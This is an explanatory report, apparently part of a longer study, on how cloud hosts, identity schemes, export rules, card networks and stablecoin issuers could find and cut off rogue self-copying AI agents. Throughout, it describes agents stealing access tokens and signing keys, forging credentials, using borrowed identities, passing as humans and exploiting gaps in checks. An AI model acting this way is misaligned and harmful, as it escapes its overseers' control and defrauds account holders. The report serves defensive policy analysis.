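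Chan and colleagues describe how agent IDs could speed up a takedown. In one example, an agent presents its ID to every service it uses. When it starts flooding discussion forums, the forums block that ID and report it to the company running the agent. After several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and, if necessary, shuts the agent down. In another example, police trace a set of agents making scam calls back to the agent that created them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police could probably do this by tracking network addresses, only more slowly.

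An ID also has to be hard to fake. The recipient must be able to check that nobody has altered it, that the claimed issuer created it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Digital signatures can help with these checks, but they cannot show whether the issuer is trustworthy.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The paper compares this to a car's licence plate. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties. Identity binding is the most useful part of the proposal for a supplier, but the record can go out of date, since it still shows an owner if someone launches an agent and then abandons it. A registry could catch some of these cases by requiring owners to confirm regularly that they are still in charge of the agent.

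The identifier must also work across companies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, meaningful only within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Only a global identifier would let a host in one country warn a bank in another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers whose uniqueness comes from cryptography, with no central provider. A rogue agent could generate one too, so a supplier would still need someone it trusts to vouch for the agent.

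Payment companies have gone furthest in putting this into practice. *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare worked with Visa and Mastercard on schemes in which a shopping agent signs its web requests with a secret key, so that the shop can recognise a registered agent and link it to a consumer. In Visa's scheme, shops check the signature against a directory of agents' public keys that Visa operates, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol TAP explained*. That directory is in effect a registry, although Visa built it for shopping rather than for renting servers.

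### Refusing agents without an identifier

A rogue agent won't identify itself, which limits the use of IDs. If the agent has escaped its user's control but still runs on a company's service, the company could attach the ID automatically. However, the agents in the July break-in used other people's accounts and relayed their requests through outside services, which might not have passed an ID on.

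For other agents, the usual suggestion is that suppliers could refuse anyone without an ID. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* describes a planned Cloudflare setting that would let online shops block most automated traffic but admit agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. A hosting company could apply a similar rule when customers open accounts.

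Even partial adoption of agent IDs would help. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 accounts run by agents, one of them rogue. If 95 per cent of the authorised agents carry valid IDs, the supplier has only about 51 unidentified accounts to investigate. It could limit their spending or speed while it investigates. Chan and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024, arguing that services should still admit agents without IDs. They thought requiring IDs made most sense for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people.

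Strict refusal is difficult in practice because many people legitimately run agents on their own or rented hardware, with no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. If that service gave an ID to anyone who asked, rogue agents could get one too. Verifying a responsible person first would make the service more useful but also more intrusive.

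Agents can also borrow or steal IDs. In the July break-in, agents found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and stole a signing key that let them forge administrator credentials for OpenAI's software store. The signatures in the card schemes prevent anyone from reusing an old request, but a thief with the secret key can sign new ones. But if all suppliers checked the same list of revoked IDs, one report could block a stolen ID everywhere.

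The hardest case is an agent that poses as a human customer, because a rule against unidentified agents has no effect if the supplier takes the agent for a person. Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behavioural tests that websites use to detect bots, but already regarded them as a stopgap in 2024 because software was getting better at passing them. To close this gap, a supplier has to verify the identity of every customer, including the human ones.

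## Cloud and data-centre operators

A cloud operator owns the machines it rents out, so it can stop a copy of a rogue agent running on one within minutes of deciding to. Most of the copy's lifetime passes before that decision. How quickly the operator decides depends on what it learned about the customer at sign-up, what it can observe afterwards, and how it handles complaints.

### From sign-up to suspension

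A rogue agent trying to rent two GPUs from a large cloud company would have to give a name, a billing address and a payment card. The company would also record the agent's network address, device and language settings. Some customers also supply tax numbers or government identity documents. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI regulation, customers can fake much of this information. A successful payment shows that the card works, but it is weak evidence of who is using it.

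Large clouds usually cap the number of GPUs a new account can rent, and the customer has to ask for a higher quota. That request gives staff a reason to look at the account again, especially if the request is large, but an order for two GPUs is unremarkable. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that customers who want thousands of GPUs usually have to negotiate with a sales team.

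Once the servers are running, the operator knows which chips the customer is using and for how many hours, because it charges for them. Customers would struggle to falsify these records. The operator can also measure power use and the traffic between machines, though a customer willing to accept slower performance can disguise some of this activity. It normally can't inspect the customer's code, data or model, because cloud companies design their services to keep these private.

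Researchers have trained software to infer from such measurements what a GPU is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but on fairly uniform research data, and it warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in real use. Better accuracy would not help much against rogue agents, because regulators would want classifiers that distinguish training a model from running one, and a rogue agent running a model on two GPUs looks like a small company doing the same.

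Suspicion will therefore often start with an outside complaint to the operator's abuse desk. The desk's options depend on what the complaint contains. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and says operators do it widely. To cut off a particular model wherever it ran, an operator in 2024 would have had to look at customers' code or data. If police warned an operator that copies of a certain open-weight model were spreading, the operator could not simply search its machines for them. It would need an account name, a network address or a payment detail to start from.

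An operator can restrict an account without fully suspending it. It can stop one workload, reduce the number of chips, or hold back new servers while it asks questions, much as a bank delays a suspicious transfer. Holding back new servers is the most useful of these against an agent that copies itself. Giving a customer 24 hours to answer an abuse report uses up a quarter of the four-day limit in the earlier example. Blocking new servers during that time would at least stop the agent from multiplying through that account, and an innocent customer would lose little.

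To suspend an account fully, an operator needs to disable its login keys and stop every server it controls. If the operator stops only the server named in the complaint, the agent may still have working keys, which it could use to start another server in a different region.

Deleting the servers immediately would be a mistake, because they may hold the addresses of other copies of the agent, the keys to a wallet, or the name of whoever launched it. The operator can first disconnect a server from the network, then copy its disk and, where possible, its memory before switching it off. Switching it off erases anything held only in memory. If the server uses "confidential computing", which some operators offer, a copy of the memory may be useless because the hardware prevents the operator from reading the customer's data.

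Account records are easier to keep. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while it seeks a warrant or other legal order. This can't recover records that the provider has already deleted. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends a law requiring cloud companies to keep relevant records from the start.

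### Smaller clouds, resellers and colocation sites

Large clouds are only part of the market. Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out AI chips, resellers rent capacity from an operator and rent it to their own customers, and colocation sites provide space, power and a network connection for machines that other companies own.

| Supplier | Whom it knows | What it can switch off |
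|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The account holder | The server or the whole account |
| Specialist GPU cloud | The account holder | The server or the whole account |
| Reseller | Its own customer, whom the operator behind it may not know | The customer's access |
| Colocation site | The company that owns the machines | Power, network connection and physical access |

Specialist clouds' privacy policies allow them to collect broadly the same information as the large companies. The two groups are more likely to differ in how thoroughly they check that information and how many staff they have reading abuse reports at weekends.

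A complaint takes longer to act on when a reseller rented out the server. The operator can trace an attacking server to the reseller's account, but it may have to ask the reseller who is using it. If the victim's complaint takes a day to reach the operator, another to reach the reseller and a third to reach someone who acts on it, the copy has had three days to reproduce. The operator could suspend the reseller's entire account, but that would also cut off the reseller's other customers. Egan and Heim propose that operators ask large customers who they sublet computing power to, which would at least shorten the search.

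A colocation site is further still from the user. Its operator cannot log in to the machines in the building, so it must usually choose between persuading their owner to act and disconnecting everything the owner runs there. Some GPU marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and do not check customers' identities. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency users can open accounts and move funds without registration.

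How much these weaker links matter depends on how many chips they account for, and public data on this is poor. In 2023, Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above ten megawatts, enough for a large training run. US technology companies owned most of them, and Europe hosted about a quarter of all data centres. Only a minority of the large sites held AI chips, and the exact number was unknown. Egan and Heim named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle among the companies offering or using the most advanced computing power. Operators have built a great deal since then, so the estimate is a better guide to the industry's structure than to its current size.

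Even in a very concentrated market, small copies of a rogue agent would have chips to run on. If the world had ten million AI chips, and five companies that held 90 per cent of them refused every rogue agent, the remaining million could still run 500,000 copies that needed two chips each.

### Identity checks and stolen accounts

Stricter identity checks at sign-up would make it harder for an agent to open accounts in bulk. An agent has no "biometric anchor" (*AI Identity*, 2026), meaning no face or fingerprint that a supplier could match to a record. A check that compares a live face with a passport photograph should therefore be harder for an agent to pass than one that asks for a card number.

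In the RepliBench tests, published by Black and colleagues in 2025, models could deploy servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built RepliBench, has since reported higher scores in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Across 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

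The combined score doesn't show how often the newer models passed an identity check. The tests were also simplified, and the institute warned that success in them might not carry over to the real tasks. Still, models' ability to gain access was improving quickly in 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. If an operator relied on identity checks alone, an agent would face a barrier only at the start and would have to pass it only once per account. A person might also pass the check for the agent, knowingly or not.

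A stolen account avoids the check because its owner has already passed it. The thief also gets the owner's payment history and GPU quota. Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense, and a rogue agent could use one to run copies of itself.

The cloud operator can't prevent this by itself. Operators are usually responsible for the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer decides who can log in and protects the keys. The customer also pays the bill, so they have a good chance of noticing the theft, though perhaps not soon. At the prices Palisade gives, two H100s would add $3,600 to $5,760 to a 30-day bill. A student would notice that at once, but a large company might not. An alert on the first unexpected GPU rental could reduce the delay from weeks to hours.

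Credentials tied to a program are harder to steal than passwords or keys stored in files. *AI Identity* describes SPIRE, software that checks a program before giving it a credential. SPIRE can examine the program's user account, the fingerprint of its software package and the cloud server it runs on, so another program on the same machine can't get the credential just by requesting it. These checks don't help if a rogue agent takes over the approved program.

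Stolen accounts also need a more careful response, since suspending everything could shut down the victim's business. If the operator can tell which servers the thief started, it can stop those and cancel the stolen keys. A verified identity is useful here, even though it did not keep the agent out, because it gives the operator someone to phone who can say within minutes whether the new servers are legitimate.

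### The case for identity checks on computing power

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks for buyers of very large amounts of computing power. They argued mainly that an operator can limit or end a rental at any time, whereas the government can neither recall an exported chip nor control its use. Operators already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply a threshold without reading customers' data.

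Besides a payment card, a company would provide proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, the purpose of the rental, and the names, home addresses and identity numbers of the people who ultimately own or control the company. The operator would check these details against government registers, watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and report customers matching a high-risk profile. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which operators would deny unverified customers computing power above a threshold and regulators would inspect the records.

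In a footnote to their paper, Egan and Heim consider a rogue AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity should stop it. But their proposed threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model such as GPT-4, would miss most such agents. They put the cost of that computation at about $50 million, which at Palisade's prices would rent two H100s for roughly 700 to 1,100 years. Their main proposal also excludes computing power used to run models rather than train them.

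A less prominent suggestion in the same paper would do more. It would require light checks on all cloud customers and thorough checks on only the largest. The light checks are the ones that matter for rogue agents, and they would need to establish that a real person or company is responsible for the account and can answer a call.

Cost is a serious objection to extending checks this far. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few large customers, but that reasoning fails if the checks apply to everyone who wants two GPUs. An operator could keep the cost down by automating the first check and having staff review only accounts that also show other warning signs, although agents have the best chance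 of passing automated checks.

Lowering the threshold also strengthens the privacy objection. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' personal data much more strictly than information about companies, and a scheme for frontier developers would deal mostly with companies. A universal scheme would collect identity documents from students and hobbyists, and any operator could leak them. Egan and Heim warn that checks in one country alone could drive privacy-minded customers to operators elsewhere. Confirming customers' identities without having operators keep the documents would reduce the risk of leaks but leave investigators with less information.

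Shell companies can defeat even thorough checks. A registered company with a bank account may conceal who controls it, or may no longer be controlled by anyone. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury from January 2024 would help. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed much of that help. Operators could still commission their own investigations of large customers, as banks do for high-risk clients, but investigating a customer who rents a few hundred dollars of compute would cost more than the operator earns from the rental.

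Customers can also split their purchases to stay below a threshold. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers divided their money among several accounts or days. A self-copying agent would stay below a threshold without intending to, because each copy needs only a small rental. To detect this, operators would have to compare customer records with one another, which raises questions under competition law. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It could find a card or document used at both companies, but it could not link two copies with separate identities.

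The banking record also shows that a legal duty may achieve little until someone enforces it. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Identity checks are still useful despite these objections. In the earlier example of copies that last eight days, refusing half of the agent's attempts to open accounts was enough to make it die out eventually. The checks are much weaker against an agent that needs only one account and has time to find a careless operator.

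### What US law requires

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud companies had no obligation to actively verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. To combat cybercrime and espionage, President Trump had already ordered the Department of Commerce in January 2021 to make cloud companies identify foreign account holders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added requirements, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have implemented both orders.

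Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place, and the department had not issued a final rule by the middle of that year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, from June 2025, still described identity checks by large cloud providers as a proposal. The proposed rule would have suited rogue agents better than any measure based on training scale, because it covered ordinary cloud accounts. An agent using an American's identity might still have passed as a domestic customer.

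The newest US requirement is an export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Department rule has been in force since 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips that they cannot buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to the bureau's position, taken in 2009 and again in 2014, that export rules did not apply to renting out computing power through the cloud.

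The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that selects posts on social media.

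According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies if the party exporting or transferring the chips knows, at the time of the transaction, that they will serve this purpose. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer knowledge from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

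A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence if it later begins to provide significant computing power to covered companies. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, either in one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

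12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The larger Qwen model in Palisade's replication test ran on two H100s. One copy therefore uses about 31,600 units, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the threshold, and it would take 380 copies to reach it. At the earlier replication rate of 0.25 a day, and with no removals, the expected number of copies doubles about every 2.8 days and grows from one to 380 in nearly 24 days. Renting the chips for 380 copies would cost between $46,000 and $73,000 a day. One copy of a more powerful model that needed seventy-two H100s would still use less than a tenth of the threshold.

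This rule is also hard to use against rogue agents because it concerns companies in particular countries, and an agent has no headquarters. An agent with an account in the name of a small French or American company would be outside the rule even if it rented a thousand chips. Copies of an agent spread across unconnected data centres would not be counted together.

The rule could still catch a few cases. A data centre investigating its customers might discover an agent operating through an account held by a Chinese company or its shell company. An agent that tried to assemble a very large cluster would face more questions about ownership than before. The investigations also leave records, which might help police trace an account later. But the rule would barely affect a small open-weight agent with an ordinary-looking account.

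### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would build controls into the chips themselves. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place would send it a message and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. A chip with remote disabling would stop working on command or need regular permission to continue.

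Location checks are closer to use. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require them for export-controlled chips. By late 2025, Nvidia was developing optional software to help data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their approximate locations. The company opposed remote disabling, and said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Its objection has some merit, because anyone who stole the means of sending the disabling command could also use it to shut down hospitals and banks.

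Against rogue agents, a location check would mainly help police find smuggled or privately owned chips. A chip rented from an ordinary data centre would pass the check because it is where it should be. Remote disabling could stop a copy of an agent on hardware whose owner refused to cooperate, but only if the chips were built with the feature and someone had identified which ones to disable.

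## Banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers

Whoever can block a rogue agent's payments can end its server rental, because hosts suspend customers who stop paying, whether or not they recognise the customer as a rogue agent. Companies that carry payments from the agent's own customers can also cut off its income, though this takes longer to have an effect if the agent has savings.

### Four ways to pay a host

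A card payment involves five parties, as McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues explain in *Priceless* (2012). The customer gives a card number to the seller, in this case a hosting company. The seller's bank (the acquiring bank) then sends a request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, asking the customer's bank (the issuing bank) to approve the payment. The answer often comes back within seconds, and the money follows about a day later.

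The issuing bank can decline any payment. The acquiring bank can close the seller's account, and the network can fine banks that break its rules or bar them from serving sellers. Acquiring banks have their own reason to be careful, because cardholders can dispute a payment many months later, and the acquiring bank bears the loss if the seller has disappeared.

In a bank transfer, the sender's bank can refuse or delay the payment, and the recipient's bank can freeze the money if it is still in the account. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they suspect fraud.

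A stablecoin payment doesn't need anyone's approval. The sender signs it with a secret key, and the computers that maintain the blockchain record it. Algithami stresses in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) that nobody can reverse such a payment once it is final, and that whoever holds the key controls the money. Bitcoin payments work the same way, except that Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze the money left in a wallet.

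| Payment rail | Who can stop it | On what authority | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Issuing bank, acquiring bank or card network | Contracts, network rules, sanctions law | Seconds for one payment; usually within a month of a complaint for a seller's account |
| Bank transfer | Either bank | Account terms, money-laundering and sanctions law, court orders | Before the money leaves, or while it is still in the recipient's account |
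| Stablecoin | The issuer | Its own terms, police requests, court orders | Under an hour in an emergency; much longer if the issuer waits for a court |
| Bitcoin or ether | Nobody on the network itself; exchanges and sellers can refuse it | Exchanges' terms, money-laundering law | Only when the money reaches them |

### Spam sellers and their banks

The best evidence that payments are a chokepoint comes from research on junk email. Around 2010, sellers of counterfeit drugs, watches and software paid spammers a commission, often 40 per cent of each sale, to bring customers to their websites. Levchenko and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the hardest part of this business to replace. They followed links in spam to the shops, worked out which sales programme ran each one, and attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. The card issuer helped them identify the seller's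 bank for each payment.

Thirteen banks handled all 76 of the purchases that received card approval. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95 per cent of the spam, and one bank in Azerbaijan served those behind over 60 per cent. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the domain names, but a seller could replace a domain within minutes for a few dollars or less. A new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and the researchers found no provider that offered one in under five days. When they repeated their purchases over the next four months, only one new bank appeared.

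Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted banks. A few undercover purchases would keep the blacklist current, and it could change faster than sellers could find new banks.

In 2011 brand owners began to put pressure on the acquiring banks. A company would buy a counterfeit of its own product, identify the account that took the money, and complain to the card network. The network then told the acquiring bank to deal with the seller or face fines. McCoy and colleagues used these complaints as a natural experiment. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases, 429 of them successfully, from 25 pharmacy and 15 software programmes. They compared the results with records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account stopped taking payments within 30 days of a complaint.

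They also recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme:

| Next purchase, after an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints led sellers to lose their banks much more often than their businesses. Purchases ended for good at 6 of 16 software accounts after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 where nobody had complained. For pharmacies the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make them any more likely to stop selling. These numbers are small, but the sellers' own messages support the difference between the two trades. One forum member wrote that every counterfeit software programme had closed.

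McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large software maker, which pursued all the programmes at once and went after each new account they opened. Eventually, even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to accept the programmes as customers. The action against pharmacies was less consistent, and their trade was bigger and more profitable.

Moving to a new bank also cost sellers money. Companies that process payments for risky businesses commonly hold back 10 per cent of sales for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. The holdback could also hurt a rogue agent. In the earlier example, losing a tenth of its revenue was enough to make an agent that earned $200 a day die out.

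The sellers also adapted. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. The share of pharmacy payments carrying a false description of the business, such as "grocery store", rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to about 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Other sellers screened customers for undercover buyers, but this lost them sales. After one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders went through.

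A rogue agent that sold to the general public would need card payments as much as the spam sellers did. When those sellers lost their banks and tried Bitcoin, it failed because their customers didn't use it. An agent whose customers were businesses or other agents might not have that problem today. The complaints also depended on companies with a grievance and the money to pursue it. Thirty days is far too slow to keep the average lifetime of copies below four days, so card networks are better placed to reduce the income of the whole population of copies than to catch individual ones.

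### The WikiLeaks blockade

Card companies can move faster than that when a case becomes a political emergency. WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. PayPal closed its account on 3 December, Mastercard announced on 6 December that it would stop payments, and Visa followed on 7 December. Bank of America did the same on 18 December.

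The companies cited their own terms of service when they cut off WikiLeaks. No court had ordered them to do so, and no prosecutor had charged WikiLeaks with a crime. PayPal also pointed to a letter in which the US State Department called the publication illegal. A US senator had publicly urged companies hosting WikiLeaks to drop it. WikiLeaks said it had lost 95 per cent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing in October 2011 to raise money.

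Undoing the blockade took much longer. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Visa's local partner for closing its account. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled for DataCell in April 2013, more than two years after the cut-off. WikiLeaks had started accepting bitcoin in June 2011, and it survived the blockade.

Card networks would probably treat a notorious rogue agent as they treated WikiLeaks, but they would not do the same to an obscure one. WikiLeaks was an easy target because it was famous and collected donations openly through a few accounts. The networks could not have found fifty small sellers as quickly if each had used a different borrowed name, however much pressure they faced.

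### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

Stablecoin issuers usually freeze coins at the request of police, though exchanges and victims' lawyers also ask for freezes. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, reported in April 2026 that it worked with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries and froze assets at their request. Whoever asks has to supply the wallet addresses, because the issuer doesn't know who owns most of the wallets that hold its coins.

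The issuer then decides whether to act. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that critics fault Tether for acting inconsistently. Until recently, Circle acted only on a court order, which protected its users better but could arrive too late to matter. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC make up 86 per cent of stablecoins in circulation, so the two companies are nearly as dominant as the three banks that served the spam sellers.

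To freeze an address, the issuer sends a transaction that adds it to a blacklist in the blockchain program that records who owns the coins. At Tether, several people have to sign, which can leave a gap between the first signature and the freeze. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that one such gap had lasted 44 minutes, and that wallet owners had moved about $78 million during gaps since 2017. Tether could close the gap by collecting the signatures privately and then publishing a single transaction.

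Once the blockchain has recorded the freeze transaction, the program blocks transfers of the coins out of that address, whichever country their owner is in. One operation can cover several wallets. On 9 November 2026, Tether blocked five addresses holding about $24 million in the same Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). The issuer can later destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements to a victim. The freeze does not affect any bitcoin or ether the owner holds.

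On 29 October 2026 North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. The theft tested how quickly stablecoin issuers could freeze stolen funds. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the tracing company TRM Labs, reports that Tether made its first freeze, of $971 million, 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Both companies acted at the request of Binance and the US government, and their totals later rose to more than $1.5 billion for Tether and $1.1 billion for Circle.

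Forty minutes is quick for a company, but a program could exchange a stablecoin for bitcoin many times in that period. Few rogue agents would attract such an effort anyway. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding $2.24 billion in a recent 12-month period, or about 13 addresses a day with an average of roughly $460,000 each. The agent in the earlier example, with a surplus of $50 a day, would need about 25 years to save that much. If a thousand copies of an agent each made 0.25 new copies a day, and each new copy had its own wallet, they would add 250 wallets a day. It would be hard to compile a list of all these wallets, which somebody would need to do before they could easily be blacklisted.

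Issuers are freezing more funds. Tether had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026. By November the total was over $7 billion across 73 countries, according to *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026). The Binance case accounts for more than half of the increase. It was a much bigger departure for Circle, since AMLBot had counted only about $109 million in Circle freezes for 2023 to 2025.

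On 12 November, Tether, the blockchain network Tron and the tracing company Chainalysis announced a task force that would freeze suspected criminal money on Tron without waiting for a report. The task force has no verified results yet, according to 채. This approach would work better against rogue agents than freezing on request, because it does not depend on a victim coming forward. The task force would still need a way to tell a rogue agent's wallet from one belonging to an authorised agent that also buys computing power with stablecoins.

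Tether has unblocked only 3.6 per cent of the addresses it has ever blacklisted. It may seldom blacklist an address by mistake, but the low figure is worrying because it could also mean that owners find a freeze very hard to challenge.

The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers licensed under it to be technically able to seize, freeze or destroy their coins or prevent their transfer, and to obey any lawful order to do so. The order must come from a federal agency or a court under federal law, identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. An order against every wallet that a certain agent controls would probably be too vague, so investigators would again need a list of addresses.

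US exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if that issuer can and does comply with such orders. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It also subjects issuers to the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, so they must identify their direct customers and report suspicious activity. Most holders are not direct customers, because they bought their coins on an exchange or received them as payment. A rogue agent paid in stablecoins could therefore hold them without the issuer checking an identity.

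### Money without an issuer

After the first freezes, the Binance thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. Bitcoin has no body that can move coins without the holder's key, but some of the smaller networks built on top of Ethereum do. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the security council of one such network, Arbitrum, moved stolen assets without the thieves' key.

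Investigators can still follow money while nobody can freeze it. Every Bitcoin and Ethereum transaction is public, so a tracing company can follow the money from a known address. The company groups addresses that probably have the same owner, for instance because they jointly funded one transaction, and labels those that belong to exchanges. When the money reaches an exchange, the exchange can freeze it, and police can ask for the customer's name.

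Tracing payments could help against a rogue agent even if no funds were recovered. An enforcer needs to find the hosts that run the agent's copies, and if one wallet pays for several copies, its payments lead to those hosts.

But thieves can move stolen money faster than investigators can trace it. Within five days of the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the thieves had converted part of it to bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Mixing services such as Tornado Cash pool many users' coins to hide who paid whom, and a few currencies, such as Monero, conceal the parties and amounts altogether. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expected recovery in the Binance case to depend on whether investigators found the money at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes'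 *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

Most suppliers want ordinary money, so an agent that holds cryptocurrency usually needs an exchange to convert it. In the United States, the European Union and many other places, exchanges have to verify their customers. Under the "travel rule", they must also pass the names of the sender and recipient to the exchange receiving a transfer. In the EU, this has applied to transfers of any size since December 2024.

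The checks have serious gaps. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined a Binance-hosted address that the US Treasury has linked to a money launderer for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. The address had received nearly all its funds, more than $700,000, from accounts at the US exchange Coinbase. ICIJ also found that a Russian who specialised in laundering cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme held an account at another exchange. An agent using a borrowed identity to convert a few hundred dollars a week would be much harder to notice than either.

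If a host accepts bitcoin directly, the agent doesn't need an exchange, but the host probably does, since it has to pay for electricity and chips. Exchanges could refuse the host's deposits until it stopped hosting the agent, but this would take time and would also affect its other customers' payments.

### Payment systems built for agents

Payment companies have designed several systems for agents that shop on a person's behalf. For a supplier trying to keep out rogue agents, the main difference between these systems is whether they require an identifiable person to be responsible for the payment.

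Visa and Mastercard both have payment schemes for registered agents. Visa's links the agent to a consumer. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token in place of the card number, and the network or the issuing bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card. In both schemes a bank has already checked the cardholder's identity, and the shop, the issuing bank and the network can each refuse a payment. But an agent that has somebody's card number can bypass these schemes by typing the number into an ordinary checkout page, as a person would.

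Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user agreed to. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in November 2026. The user first approves a "mandate", which can limit the amount, the sellers and the time. A second mandate fixes the contents of the basket, and the agent signs a third with its own key to make the payment.

AP2 lets the buyer choose the payment rail, and how much it reveals about the buyer depends on that choice. With a card payment, a bank knows who the cardholder is, but with stablecoins the signature proves only that someone controlled a key, so a rogue agent with its own wallet could approve its own mandate.

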